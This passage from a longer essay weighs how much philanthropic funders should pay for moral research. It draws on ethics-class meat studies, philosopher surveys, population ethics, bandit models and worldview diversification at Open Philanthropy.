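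Teaching can also change behaviour. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. The first group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for fifty minutes. The second did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a related video. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

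In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus receipts covered 13,642 purchases by 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A second measure, based on $10 vouchers for one campus restaurant, showed no difference between the groups, but students used only a third of the vouchers.

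The experiment was controlled but not fully randomised. Students sorted themselves into discussion sections more or less at random in the spring, but the researchers couldn't arrange this in the autumn. The teachers also chose their topics, and everyone who taught the meat sections was a vegetarian. Students may have been responding to the argument, the video or the teacher.

A follow-up separated these influences to some extent. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had 730 students read the same article, and showed about half of them the video, which includes footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating such meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no detectable difference to it. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while it stayed constant among students who weren't taking the classes. (The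 researchers picked that comparison group by student number, not by random assignment, and had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught.)

An article and a discussion changed students' opinions as much without the upsetting film as with it, which is mildly encouraging. But the teachers mattered too. On a scale from −3 to +3, students of teachers who said they were vegetarian averaged 0.32 on questions about meat, and students of teachers who said they weren't averaged −0.19. Even students of teachers who said they ate meat moved towards the article's conclusion, so the teacher's example can't explain the whole change.

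### Telling discovery from drift

One sign that reflection discovers values would be that people who start with different moral views come to agree. How strong this evidence is depends on what they are discovering. If there are moral facts that hold for everyone, lasting disagreement among careful people suggests that some of them are mistaken. But if each person is discovering her own idealised values, two people can disagree forever even if both get theirs right. It would then be more useful to compare several versions of the same person who had reflected in different ways.

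People might still disagree after reasoning carefully. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter model a community whose members each adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. Every member is certain to reach a set of views that fit together, but the community rarely settles on a small number of such sets. A person's sense that her views fit together is therefore weak evidence that she would have reached the same views by another route.

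The foundation head can't relive her year in a different order, but she could test the effect of order on other people. She could give pairs of similar readers the same books about wolves and deer, with one reader in each pair starting with the wolves and the other with the deer. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the books persuade by their reasons and that readers side with whichever book they read last. A pair has an 80% chance of agreeing if the books persuade by their reasons, and a 20% chance if readers side with the last book. If one pair agreed, her credence that the books persuade by their reasons would rise from 50% to 80%.

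Agreement among readers is much less informative if every book favors the same view. The students in the meat studies read only one side, although their teachers raised objections in discussion. A good argument would shift students' views in one direction, but a one-sided reading list could do so too.

Another test Carlsmith considers is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker can talk an audience into anything, his success is no evidence for what he recommends. The first meat study provides some evidence that students don't just adopt the conclusion of whatever article they are assigned. The charity group had the same kind of reading and discussion, but afterwards its members were less inclined than the meat group to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. The test isn't decisive, though. People come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few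 regard that love as a mistake. An idea can also capture people because of its content.

It helps if a person approves of the change both before and after it. Approval afterwards is easy to produce, as the case of the brainwashed man shows. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it will want to avoid it, but one who reads it and becomes an egoist will be glad he did. The man with the robot puppy is different, since he would agree even now that he shouldn't care about its happiness if it feels nothing.

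Requiring approval beforehand would screen out the novel, but it might also screen out insights that a person can't appreciate until she has had them. A less demanding test is to ask her beforehand only whether she trusts the method, and to ask her afterwards to defend her old view. If the foundation head came to prefer B and could still explain what she had loved about a forest with wolves in it, she would probably have weighed that love against something else. If she could no longer explain it, she might simply have lost that love.

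How long a change lasts is limited evidence of whether reflection discovered a value or changed one. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of the students' campus meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The students may have stopped believing what they had learned, or they may have kept believing it and eaten meat anyway. A change that lasts may also be just a habit, like the man's contentment with being boring.

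## Whether moral philosophy makes progress

One person's changes of mind are a small sample for estimating r. Moral philosophy offers a larger one, because people have worked on it for about 2,500 years. If they have moved closer to the truth in that time, the foundation head has some reason to trust the literature on hens.

Progress is only indirect evidence of reliability, though. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes pessimism about the progress of philosophy as a whole from pessimism about the reliability of the people who do it. Her calculation depends on reliability, and some kinds of progress are much better evidence of it than others. Philosophers might come to agree on an answer, which would raise r if the answer were correct. They might rule out one version of a theory, prove that several attractive claims can't all be true, or notice a consideration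 that everyone had overlooked. Any of these would improve the debate, but might leave a funder no surer which grant to make. Philosophers, right or wrong, might also change how people behave.

### Pessimists and optimists

Dietrich (2011) argues in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* that philosophy has made no progress at all in 3,000 years. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and he soon faints from shock. In an ethics class, he hears about virtue ethics and recognises it at once. Dietrich grants that scientists are stubborn too, and that many die still rejecting a theory that has won. But he thinks science differs from philosophy because a better scientific theory convinces the next generation.

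The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because Euclid could follow much of a modern geometry class even though geometry has advanced. Aristotle would also find that nobody in the ethics class shared his view that some people are slaves by nature. Dietrich replies that philosophers learned to reject this view from everyone else.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) defends the milder claim that philosophers have made progress, but have converged on true answers to the big questions much less than people in the hard sciences have. By his count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

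Chalmers's explanation is that mathematicians start from axioms, and scientists from observations, that nobody can sensibly deny. In philosophy, he argues, almost every argument for a positive answer to a big question has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. They then adjust their theory instead of abandoning it. For example, a utilitarian who hears that her theory would permit framing an innocent man can reply that people will do more good by following a rule against it. A more careful version of utilitarianism then replaces a crude one. This is progress of a sort, but it shows little about whether utilitarianism is true.

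Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason to hope for progress in moral philosophy at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that belief in God had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality, and that very few atheists had made ethics their life's work. Many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since the 1960s, so he thought it was too early to know whether they would all come to agree, as mathematicians do.

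Parfit's argument explains how philosophers could disagree now even if careful inquiry will eventually succeed. That is a good reason to fund the subject. It is also a reason to distrust its present verdicts, since young sciences are often wrong. And the excuse gets weaker as the subject gets older. Professional philosophers have been producing more and more work, as *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes, without converging on the big questions. (Progress might speed up: Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI tools to help.)

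Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic about the record so far. In *An Argument for Optimism*, a chapter of his book *Philosophical Progress*, he argues that philosophers have already solved some problems in which several claims each look plausible but can't all be true. He thinks people miss this because a new problem on the same topic tends to be given the old one's name. His examples include free will, mind and body, and the impenetrability of matter. None of these is about what anyone ought to do, so a funder who accepts his argument still needs evidence about ethics.

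### What philosophers believe

Two surveys asked philosophers to choose between consequentialism, deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome) and virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports the results of the first, in which 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments answered thirty questions in 2009. Bourget and Chalmers ran a larger survey in 2020, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited.

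The survey team measured change by comparing similar departments in the two years, and by comparing the earlier and later answers of people who took part both times.

| View | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
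| Other, including several at once | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |

There is no sign of convergence. The three theories together lost supporters to "other", though this may be partly because the 2020 form made it easier to choose more than one answer. Eleven years is a short time, but it's about a fifth of the period Parfit thought counted.

Disagreement in the full 2020 sample limits how reliable a typical philosopher can be. In that sample, 436 people chose only virtue ethics, 373 only consequentialism and 343 only deontology. If exactly one of these theories is correct, at most 38% of those 1,152 people are right, and possibly only 30%. Someone who picked one of the three at random would be right 33% of the time.

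The most popular theory could still be much more likely to be true than that. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if the members of a group answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A similar result holds for three options, provided each person is more likely to choose the right one than either of the wrong ones.

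Applying this reasoning naively to the surveys gives absurd results. Suppose that philosophers judge independently and are 1.2 times as likely to choose the right theory as each wrong one. Virtue ethics had 93 more supporters than deontology in 2020, so someone who started with even odds should favour it by 1.2⁹³ to one, or about 23 million to one. But in 2009 deontology had about 72 more supporters than virtue ethics, which gives odds of about 500,000 to one in favour of deontology. Virtue ethics moved ahead mainly because the team invited a much wider range of philosophers in 2020. It didn't gain in similar departments between the two surveys. Where philosophers work, and presumably who taught them, seems to affect their answers a good deal, so a funder can't treat each answer as an independent piece of evidence.

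Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, worries less about independence, since philosophers seldom adopt a view just because a leading figure holds it. She doubts that philosophers meet the other condition, a better than even chance of being right. People tend to look for, invent and favour evidence for what they already believe, and being intelligent doesn't prevent this. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one showing that it deters murder and one showing that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing.

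Small differences in individual reliability greatly affect how often the majority is right. If 101 philosophers judge independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time if each philosopher is right 55% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. If they influence one another so much that they amount to only eleven independent judges, and each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right 63% of the time.

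Smith concludes that, for many questions, agreement among philosophers provides no reason to believe what they agree on. This seems too strong. The bias she describes entrenches people's initial opinions, so training may improve their reliability less than one would hope, but this doesn't show that those opinions were no better than chance. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who, like the foundation head, wants to assume that the majority view among philosophers is right 90% of the time.

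Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. In 2020, 82% said that abortion in the first trimester is permissible, and 75% said that capital punishment is not. They were almost evenly divided on eating meat in ordinary circumstances, which 48% thought permissible and 45% thought wrong. A philosopher picked at random therefore has about an even chance of being right, whichever answer is correct. Specialists in normative ethics were only slightly more likely to think eating meat wrong, at 49%.

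Younger philosophers, however, were more likely to favour veganism, and no other answer in the survey was more closely linked with age. This matches Dietrich's description of progress in science, in which the young are persuaded but the old are not. It could also be that veganism has become more common among young people in general, including philosophers.

Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views are in their profession. A funder who wants to know what philosophers think will therefore learn more from survey figures than from asking one philosopher.

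### Population ethics

Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is a useful test case. Few philosophers worked on it before the late 1960s, and since then it has attracted very able people and produced proofs.

Much of the work concerns what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, there is some much larger population, with lives barely worth living, whose existence would be better. Most people who hear this think it must be false. But suppose a life at level 100 is excellent and a life at level 1 is barely worth living, and consider three populations.

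| Population | Who exists |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 |
| B | The same million at level 101, and another 999 million at level 1 |
| C | The same 1 billion people as in B, all at level 1.2 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. Together, these comparisons imply that C is better than A, which is the kind of result that seemed repugnant. Anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject one of the two comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive.

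Gustaf Arrhenius turned puzzles of this kind into theorems. In a 2000 paper, he proved that any theory that ranks populations by people's wellbeing and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications. One is the repugnant conclusion. Another, which he called the sadistic conclusion, is that adding people with miserable lives can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. He later proved further theorems from weaker conditions, which are harder to reject.

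Parfit had hoped for a theory that would respect all the intuitions, but because of these results, nobody who understands the proofs still expects to find one. The results also force people to revise their credences. In the example, four claims can't all be true: the two comparisons, the principle that links them, and the claim that C is not better than A. Someone who was 90% sure of each claim has doubts that add up to only 40%. Since at least one claim is false, her doubts must add up to at least 100%, so her average credence in the four can be at most 75%. The proof doesn't show which claims she should doubt, and a donor's decision whether to prefer more people or happier people depends entirely on that.

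In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research. The statement made it easier to take the total view seriously. On this view, the best population is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. But the signatories didn't say the total view was true, and they disagreed about much else.

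The statement is also weak evidence about the truth, because people who disagreed with it had no reason to sign. The signatories may have reasonably become less attached to an intuition after learning how much they would have to give up to keep it, or they may have grown tired of a requirement that no attractive theory can meet. It's hard to tell which from outside the field.

### Did philosophers drive moral reform?

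Philosophers might have contributed to moral progress by recognising practical wrongs early, even if they can't agree on a theory. MacAskill and colleagues credit Locke, Mill and Singer with a large influence on moral reform. Dietrich replies that activists and political leaders turned people against slavery, and that philosophers "had to catch up". He says the same of civil rights and animal rights, and allows only a few exceptions, including Mill on women and Locke on liberty.

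The history doesn't fully support either side. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, after Locke, the philosopher of natural liberty, had invested in a slave-trading company. Yet Montesquieu and Francis Hutcheson attacked slavery in print decades before the British campaign against it began in the 1780s. Mill proposed in Parliament in 1867 that women be given the vote, but a convention at Seneca Falls in New York had demanded this in 1848, and women campaigners had organised a petition and asked him to present it. Still, Mary Wollstonecraft, also a philosopher, had made the case for women's rights in 1792. Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, eleven years after Ruth Harrison, who was not an academic, exposed factory farming in *Animal Machines*. But Jeremy Bentham had argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer.

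So philosophers were sometimes early advocates of these reforms, but usually not the only ones. It is much harder to say how much difference they made. Religious conviction, slave revolts, economic change and war are all plausible causes of the reforms. The same social changes might also have led philosophers to write their books and the public to accept them, in which case the reforms would have happened anyway.

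The list of successes is also selective, because MacAskill and colleagues include only famous names. People remember the philosophers whose causes won, and they judge those causes by moral views that the victories helped to form. If Aristotle's defence of slavery had prevailed, he would probably be on the list as a pioneer. A fair test would take every philosopher who wrote about, say, slavery before opinion changed, and count how many took the side that people now think right. That would give a rough estimate of r for one practical question.

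Dietrich observes that philosophers all know that slavery is wrong, but no two of them will explain why in the same way. He takes this to show that philosophy has failed at its job, but it also supports the optimists. Rival theories often lead to the same answer, so people can be right about a practical question while most of them are wrong about the theory behind it. So r could be a good deal higher for practical questions than for theories.

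### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) argues that present society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. One reason is the record of past societies, which MacAskill and colleagues also cite. The other is that a society can go badly wrong in many separate ways, such as by being mistaken about who matters, what harms them or what people owe to strangers. If someone is 95% sure that her society is right about each of fifteen such questions, and the questions are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is only 0.95¹⁵, or 46%.

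Williams concludes that society should treat the search for its own moral mistakes as urgent, and should keep enough resources and flexibility to correct them quickly. If he is right that a catastrophe is probably under way, finding it would be very valuable, but that doesn't show that anyone can find it. His historical argument counts slightly against r, since many of the earlier societies he cites had moral philosophers and still committed the wrongs.

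The argument from many possible mistakes also has the awkward consequence that investigation may raise more false alarms than it detects real mistakes. Suppose that society investigates all fifteen questions by a method that is right 90% of the time. On average it will correctly detect 0.7 mistakes and raise 1.4 false alarms, so about two alarms in three will be false. Investigating would still be worthwhile if responding to a false alarm did little harm compared with letting a real catastrophe continue. That might be true of abolishing cages, but not of reorganising an economy around a mistaken theory.

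### How high r could be

For broad theories, the evidence supports only a low r. The survey's limit of 38% applies to a choice among three theories, so comparing it with r requires a conversion. Suppose a source names the right theory 38% of the time and each wrong one 31% of the time. For distinguishing the right theory from either rival, it is as informative as a yes-or-no source with an r of 38/(38 + 31), or about 0.55. If reading the arguments carefully led people to the right theory half the time, the equivalent r would be 0.67, but nothing in the surveys supports that assumption. A range from 0.5 to 0.67 is therefore fairly generous.

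The range for practical questions has to be wider. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer about capital punishment, 81% gave the same one, so a typical philosopher's r on that question is either 0.81 or 0.19, depending on which answer is right. On eating meat, r is close to 0.5 whichever answer is right. The record on slavery and women's rights suggests that philosophers sometimes do better than the people around them, though by an unknown amount. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 seems defensible, with the higher values kept for questions on which people with different theories reach the same verdict.

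The foundation head's question about hens is practical, and the r of 0.728 she needs falls inside that range, so she can't tell from philosophy's record whether the literature survey is worth buying. Sophie's question, how much more her family counts than strangers do, is closer to a dispute between broad theories, and she needs an r of only 0.533. If r is 0.6, she should give up at most three years and eight months, on the same scale that gave sixteen years of study for a certain answer.

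## Dividing resources between moral views while still learning about them

Moral inquiry of uncertain reliability may not be worth paying for if someone has only one grant to make, but a foundation that makes grants every year can reuse what it learns. It can fund what looks best now, which decision theorists call exploiting, or spend some of its money finding out what would be better, which they call exploring.

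### Learning by trying

The standard model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines whose payouts she doesn't know, and can play one at a time. Each play earns her something and teaches her something about that machine. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found that she can play as well as possible by scoring each machine separately and always playing the one with the highest score. A machine's score, now called its Gittins index, is the guaranteed payment per play that would be exactly as good as trying the machine with the freedom to give up and take that payment instead. (The rule assumes that she discounts the future at a constant rate and that playing one machine tells her nothing about the others.)

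Suppose an untested charity is equally likely to do 100 units of good every year or none, and one grant will reveal which. It does 50 units a year on average, but if a funder counts each year's good as worth 90% of the previous year's, the charity's index is about 91. She should therefore try it before a proven charity that does 90 units every year. She risks losing 90 units in the first year for an equal chance of gaining ten units every year. In her last year of giving, she can't use what she learns, so the index falls to 50.

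Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, similarly argues that information is usually worth more to donors where their credences are less resilient, meaning that new evidence would change them more. For example, someone should assign a 50% chance of heads both to a coin she knows nothing about and to a coin that has landed heads half the time in a million flips. But five heads in a row should change her credence about the first coin and barely affect her credence about the second.

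Her main example is medical. Doctors can't distinguish between two equally common diseases. Each of two well-tested drugs costs $100 and adds ten years of life for patients with one disease and none for patients with the other, an average of five. A new drug at the same price works equally well on both diseases, but after a single trial it is as likely to add two years as ten, an average of six. A further trial costing $5,000 would settle the matter. If the new drug adds only two years, doctors will return to the old ones and gain three years per patient, so the trial adds 1.5 years per future patient on average. The same $5,000 would have bought fifty treatments with the new drug, worth 300 years, so the trial is worthwhile if there will be more than 200 patients. (Askell gives the threshold as 2,000, which looks like a slip.)

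Another trial of the old drugs would teach doctors almost nothing. Askell concludes that if two interventions have the same expected direct benefit, donors should generally favour the one with less evidence behind it, although many do the opposite. The argument is strongest when information is cheap, waiting does little harm and donors can use what they learn repeatedly.

### What a grant can't reveal

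A gambler can see what each machine pays. A drug trial measures years of life, and doctors already agree that more years are better. But if the foundation head spends $10 million on hen campaigns, she will learn how many hens left their cages, not how much that matters. A report that 380 million hens are out of cages is just as likely if hens don't matter as if they do, so by Bayes' theorem her credence stays at 1%, however long she funds the campaigns.

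Charity has poor feedback even about ordinary results. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, pointed out that unprofitable companies eventually shut down, while nothing similar moves charitable money towards better uses. A funder can partly fix that by measuring outcomes, but she can't learn how to value those outcomes by measuring more of them.

A grant may still teach her something about morality indirectly, because her staff will visit farms and meet people who have thought hard about animals. But she could arrange those visits and meetings for far less than $10 million. People who apply to work on hen campaigns also tend to believe that hens matter already, so if they grow more convinced on the job, that is weak evidence that they are right.

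### Moral experiments

People therefore have to explore moral views through research, argument and experience. In the draft paper *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) argue that people should sometimes do something to learn whether it is wrong. In their example, someone who usually tells white lies about a friend's clothes tells her the truth. She is a little hurt but grateful, as he predicted, so he learns nothing new about her. But if he expected to feel that he had done something wrong and he doesn't, his intuition gives him some reason to change his view of honesty, which is a kind of feedback that a grant report doesn't provide.

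He could have imagined the scene instead, but people have more reason to think carefully when their choice will affect someone. Popper and Hänni cite small studies in which people responded differently to trolley problems on paper than in virtual reality or when they believed real mice would receive shocks. The studies show that real and imagined cases produce different judgements, but they don't show which judgements are better.

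A moral experiment can teach a person much only if there is a real chance that the act is wrong. Repeating the experiment will teach people less than it seems to if many of them have intuitions that share a bias. Popper and Hänni accept both points, but they would punish even a moral pioneer's large mistakes relatively lightly, because everyone can learn from them. That leniency is hard to justify to the people the mistakes harm. John Stuart Mill defended "experiments in living" in *On Liberty* (1859) but allowed society to forbid those that harmed others.

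Crooked Timber's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's reading of Mill. Anderson treats experiments in living as a kind of therapy as well as a source of knowledge. A better view of what is good should explain both a person's crisis and her recovery. Mill's own life is an example. He grew up on Jeremy Bentham's theory of happiness, became depressed at twenty, recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry, and concluded that Bentham had left out much of what makes a life good.

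Mill could test the theory because the life in question was his own. If hens matter, they benefit from leaving their cages, but the foundation head doesn't experience that benefit. So experiments in living are better at showing people what is good for themselves than how much weight to give to others.

Whole societies can experiment too. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, argues that a political culture can justify itself by letting people reject the consensus and try alternatives. Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, argue that social experiments can show which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to achieve them, but they identify four problems, all of which could arise if a town banned eggs from caged hens. The town might learn only how the ban affects egg prices. Towns that already cared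 about hens would be the most likely to try it. Other towns might ignore the results, and poor families might lose a cheap source of protein. Barrett and Buchanan think injustice makes all four problems worse, and that experiments in severely unjust societies may set progress back. The townspeople might also come to approve of the ban simply because they had got used to it.

### How long an answer stays useful

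Research on a moral question can be worth funding even if it costs more than it adds to the value of one year's grants, because the answer can improve later grants too. The 90% reliable literature survey was worth 23,400 QALYs to the foundation head, or $2.34 million at the price of saving a year of life with nets. Suppose she gives away $10 million every year, and an equally reliable answer would require a $20 million research programme. If the answer improves each year's grants by $2.34 million, the programme pays for itself after about eight and a half years, ignoring discounting.

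| Reliability of the programme | Average gain per year | Years to recover $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.7 million | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | $2.34 million | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | $0.3 million | 67 |
| 0.7 | 0 | Never |

The gain from moral research grows with a funder's budget, so a large funder that will operate for a short time can benefit as much from it as a small one that will operate for a long time.

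If she discounts later gains by 5% a year, perhaps because the foundation might close or stop following the findings, the 90% reliable programme takes more than eleven years to pay for itself. At any discount rate above 11.7%, it never does. The calculation also assumes that the programme produces its answer immediately and that both charities can keep absorbing money at the same rate for years.

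Funding the research is also a large gamble, because all of the average gain comes from the 11% chance that the findings will favour hens. Otherwise she carries on as before and never recovers the $20 million. A board that judged the programme by whether it had changed anything would probably call it a failure.

### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving, still better known as Open Philanthropy, divides its money among several worldviews. The original case for this policy, in Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), combines at least three separate reasons.

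One reason to divide resources is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that once a cause has tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. Giving each an equal share does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving everything to the best does only 2 × 5 = 10. But if the best were more than nine times as good as each of the others, giving it everything would do more good than an equal split. By Karnofsky's figures, hen campaigns do 100 to 1,000 times as much good as malaria nets, even if a human life-year matters 10 to 100 times as much as a hen's. He accepts that the argument from diminishing returns works only when worldviews have broadly similar expected value. The argument also has little to do with moral doubt, since a funder who was certain of one moral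 theory would still spread her money if returns diminished fast enough.

Another reason to divide resources is fairness. Karnofsky imagines people with incompatible values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the rest will put some of it into the causes the others care about. On his figures, a rich person who gave away nine-tenths of her budget under this agreement would lose only half of what she could have achieved by her own values, and the others would gain a great deal. This makes sense as a rule for real people who disagree, but it is less clear why one funder owes anything to a worldview that she merely thinks might be true.

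The third reason is learning. A funder that already has staff and contacts in a cause can expand there quickly if it changes its mind. That is a good reason to keep a modest programme in each promising cause, but it can't justify giving every worldview a large share. The funder mostly learns from these programmes how to help hens or prevent pandemics, and it has to learn elsewhere how much each matters.

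Coefficient Giving's current explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews. One focuses on health and wellbeing, especially among the world's poorest people, one on preventing global catastrophes, one on scientific and technological progress, and one on including animals. The organisation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula. Most of its giving still comes from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who plan to spend nearly all of it within their lifetimes. It has set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

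In 2016, Karnofsky was unsure whether it made sense to compare the good done under different worldviews. According to the newer page, the lack of a common scale is the strongest argument for diversifying, and gathering more information can't by itself resolve disagreements about values. If "information" there means facts about charities, this is largely right. But a funder that divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview should want to know whether it has judged credibility well, and a good argument can help it find out. The four worldviews also disagree about facts, such as the extent to which research speeds up economic growth, and grants can provide evidence about those.

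### A share for each theory

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a more exact version of this practice. Their example is Jane, who has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse holds. Under MEC, deworming scores 3.4 per dollar and soup kitchens 2.6, so she should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should give 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

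Simply splitting resources between moral theories can go badly wrong. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to a theory that favours creating more happy people and a theory that opposes creating anyone. If each theory's half is spent on its first choice, one half funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories count malaria nets as good, though neither ranks them first. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore model each theory as owning its share and being able to trade, and here both would agree to spend everything on nets. Trading doesn't require a common scale for comparing value across theories, because multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten leaves the bargain unchanged. It also prevents a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes from taking the whole budget.

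Fixed annual shares can waste money even when the causes don't conflict. Suppose one worldview prioritizes animals, another prioritizes people, and each gets $5 million a year. This year a million dollars does three units of good for animals or one for people, and next year the reverse. Each worldview then achieves 20 units over the two years by its own standard. If animals got all the money this year and people got it all next year, each would achieve 30. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) recommends estimating the relative value of projects and moving money until the last dollar does equal good in every cause and every year. That would remove the waste, but it requires a common scale for comparing causes, which fixed shares were supposed to make unnecessary.

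Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* shows how much the choice of method matters. Users of the program give each worldview seats in proportion to their credence in it, then choose how the delegates will divide a budget. The team filled one parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and offered it nine hypothetical projects. Following the most popular theory sent the money to preventing global catastrophes. MEC favoured shrimp welfare and AI safety. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, while approval voting and two methods based on shares and bargaining spread the money widely. The team invented the projects and found it hard to agree on the settings, so the results aren't advice about real charities. But they suggest that a funder could gain more from studying how to handle moral doubt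 than from refining her credence in any one theory.

The method also changes what moral information is worth. Suppose the foundation head gives hens a share of her $10 million equal to her credence p that they matter. On the original example's scale, her grants have an expected value of 100,000(1 − p) + 3,800,000p² QALYs. With p at 1%, hens get $100,000. A favourable result from the 90% reliable survey would raise their share to about $830,000, whereas under MEC it would move the whole budget to hens.

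| Inquiry | Value under MEC (QALYs) | Value with proportional shares (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 37,000 | 37,600 |
| 90% reliable | 23,400 | 2,500 |
| 70% reliable | 0 | 280 |

With shares, every change in credence moves some money, so even the 70% reliable survey has a little value. But the 90% reliable survey is worth only about a tenth as much as under MEC, and the $20 million programme would take about 81 years to pay for itself. Shares also limit the damage from misplaced trust. If she believed that the survey was 90% reliable and it was really no better than a coin toss, she would lose about 2,000 QALYs on average, compared with 31,000 under MEC. (Someone who thinks the theories have no common scale would reject these comparisons.)

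### Giving later

A funder can also keep her money until she knows more. William MacAskill argued in a 2019 essay that later generations will probably understand ethics and the world better, which is a reason to save for them. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that interest rates partly reflect other people's impatience, so a donor who cares equally about people whenever they live may do more good by investing before she gives.

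Suppose other people's research will give the foundation head a 90% reliable answer for free in ten years. Her $10 million would then do 123,400 QALYs' worth of good on average instead of 100,000, if a dollar still bought as much. Waiting is worthwhile as long as her money loses less than 19% of its power to do good over the decade, or about 2.1% a year. If her investments grow by 5% a year but the cost of saving a year of life rises by 8%, waiting will yield only about 93,000 QALYs, so she should give now. If she waits, future trustees might also have other plans for the money.

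A funder who waits will learn something only if somebody does the research, and that won't happen if every funder waits for someone else to pay for it. She could pay for some of it now and save the rest of her budget, but people who need help today would still go without it. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna gave the example of lead, which does irreversible harm to children's brains. "Uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction," she said, adding that she and Moskovitz try to spend their money faster. Delay makes most sense for money whose best use depends on an open moral question. If protecting children from lead comes first under every moral view a funder takes seriously, she has no reason to wait for more moral information before funding it.

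## What research institutes have cost and produced

The world seems to spend little on the moral research that a waiting funder relies on. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that less than 0.05% of gross world product is spent on finding out what people ought to do. Gross world product was about $127 trillion a year, adjusted for local prices, so their upper bound is roughly $60 billion a year.

They based their estimate on the British government, which spent £772 billion in 2016. Of that, £300 million, or 0.04%, went through its research councils to the humanities and the economic and social sciences, and most of that paid for empirical work. They also expect governments to spend a larger share on normative questions than the private sector does, and rich countries a larger share than poor ones. So they would be very surprised if the world spent more than 0.05% on these questions.

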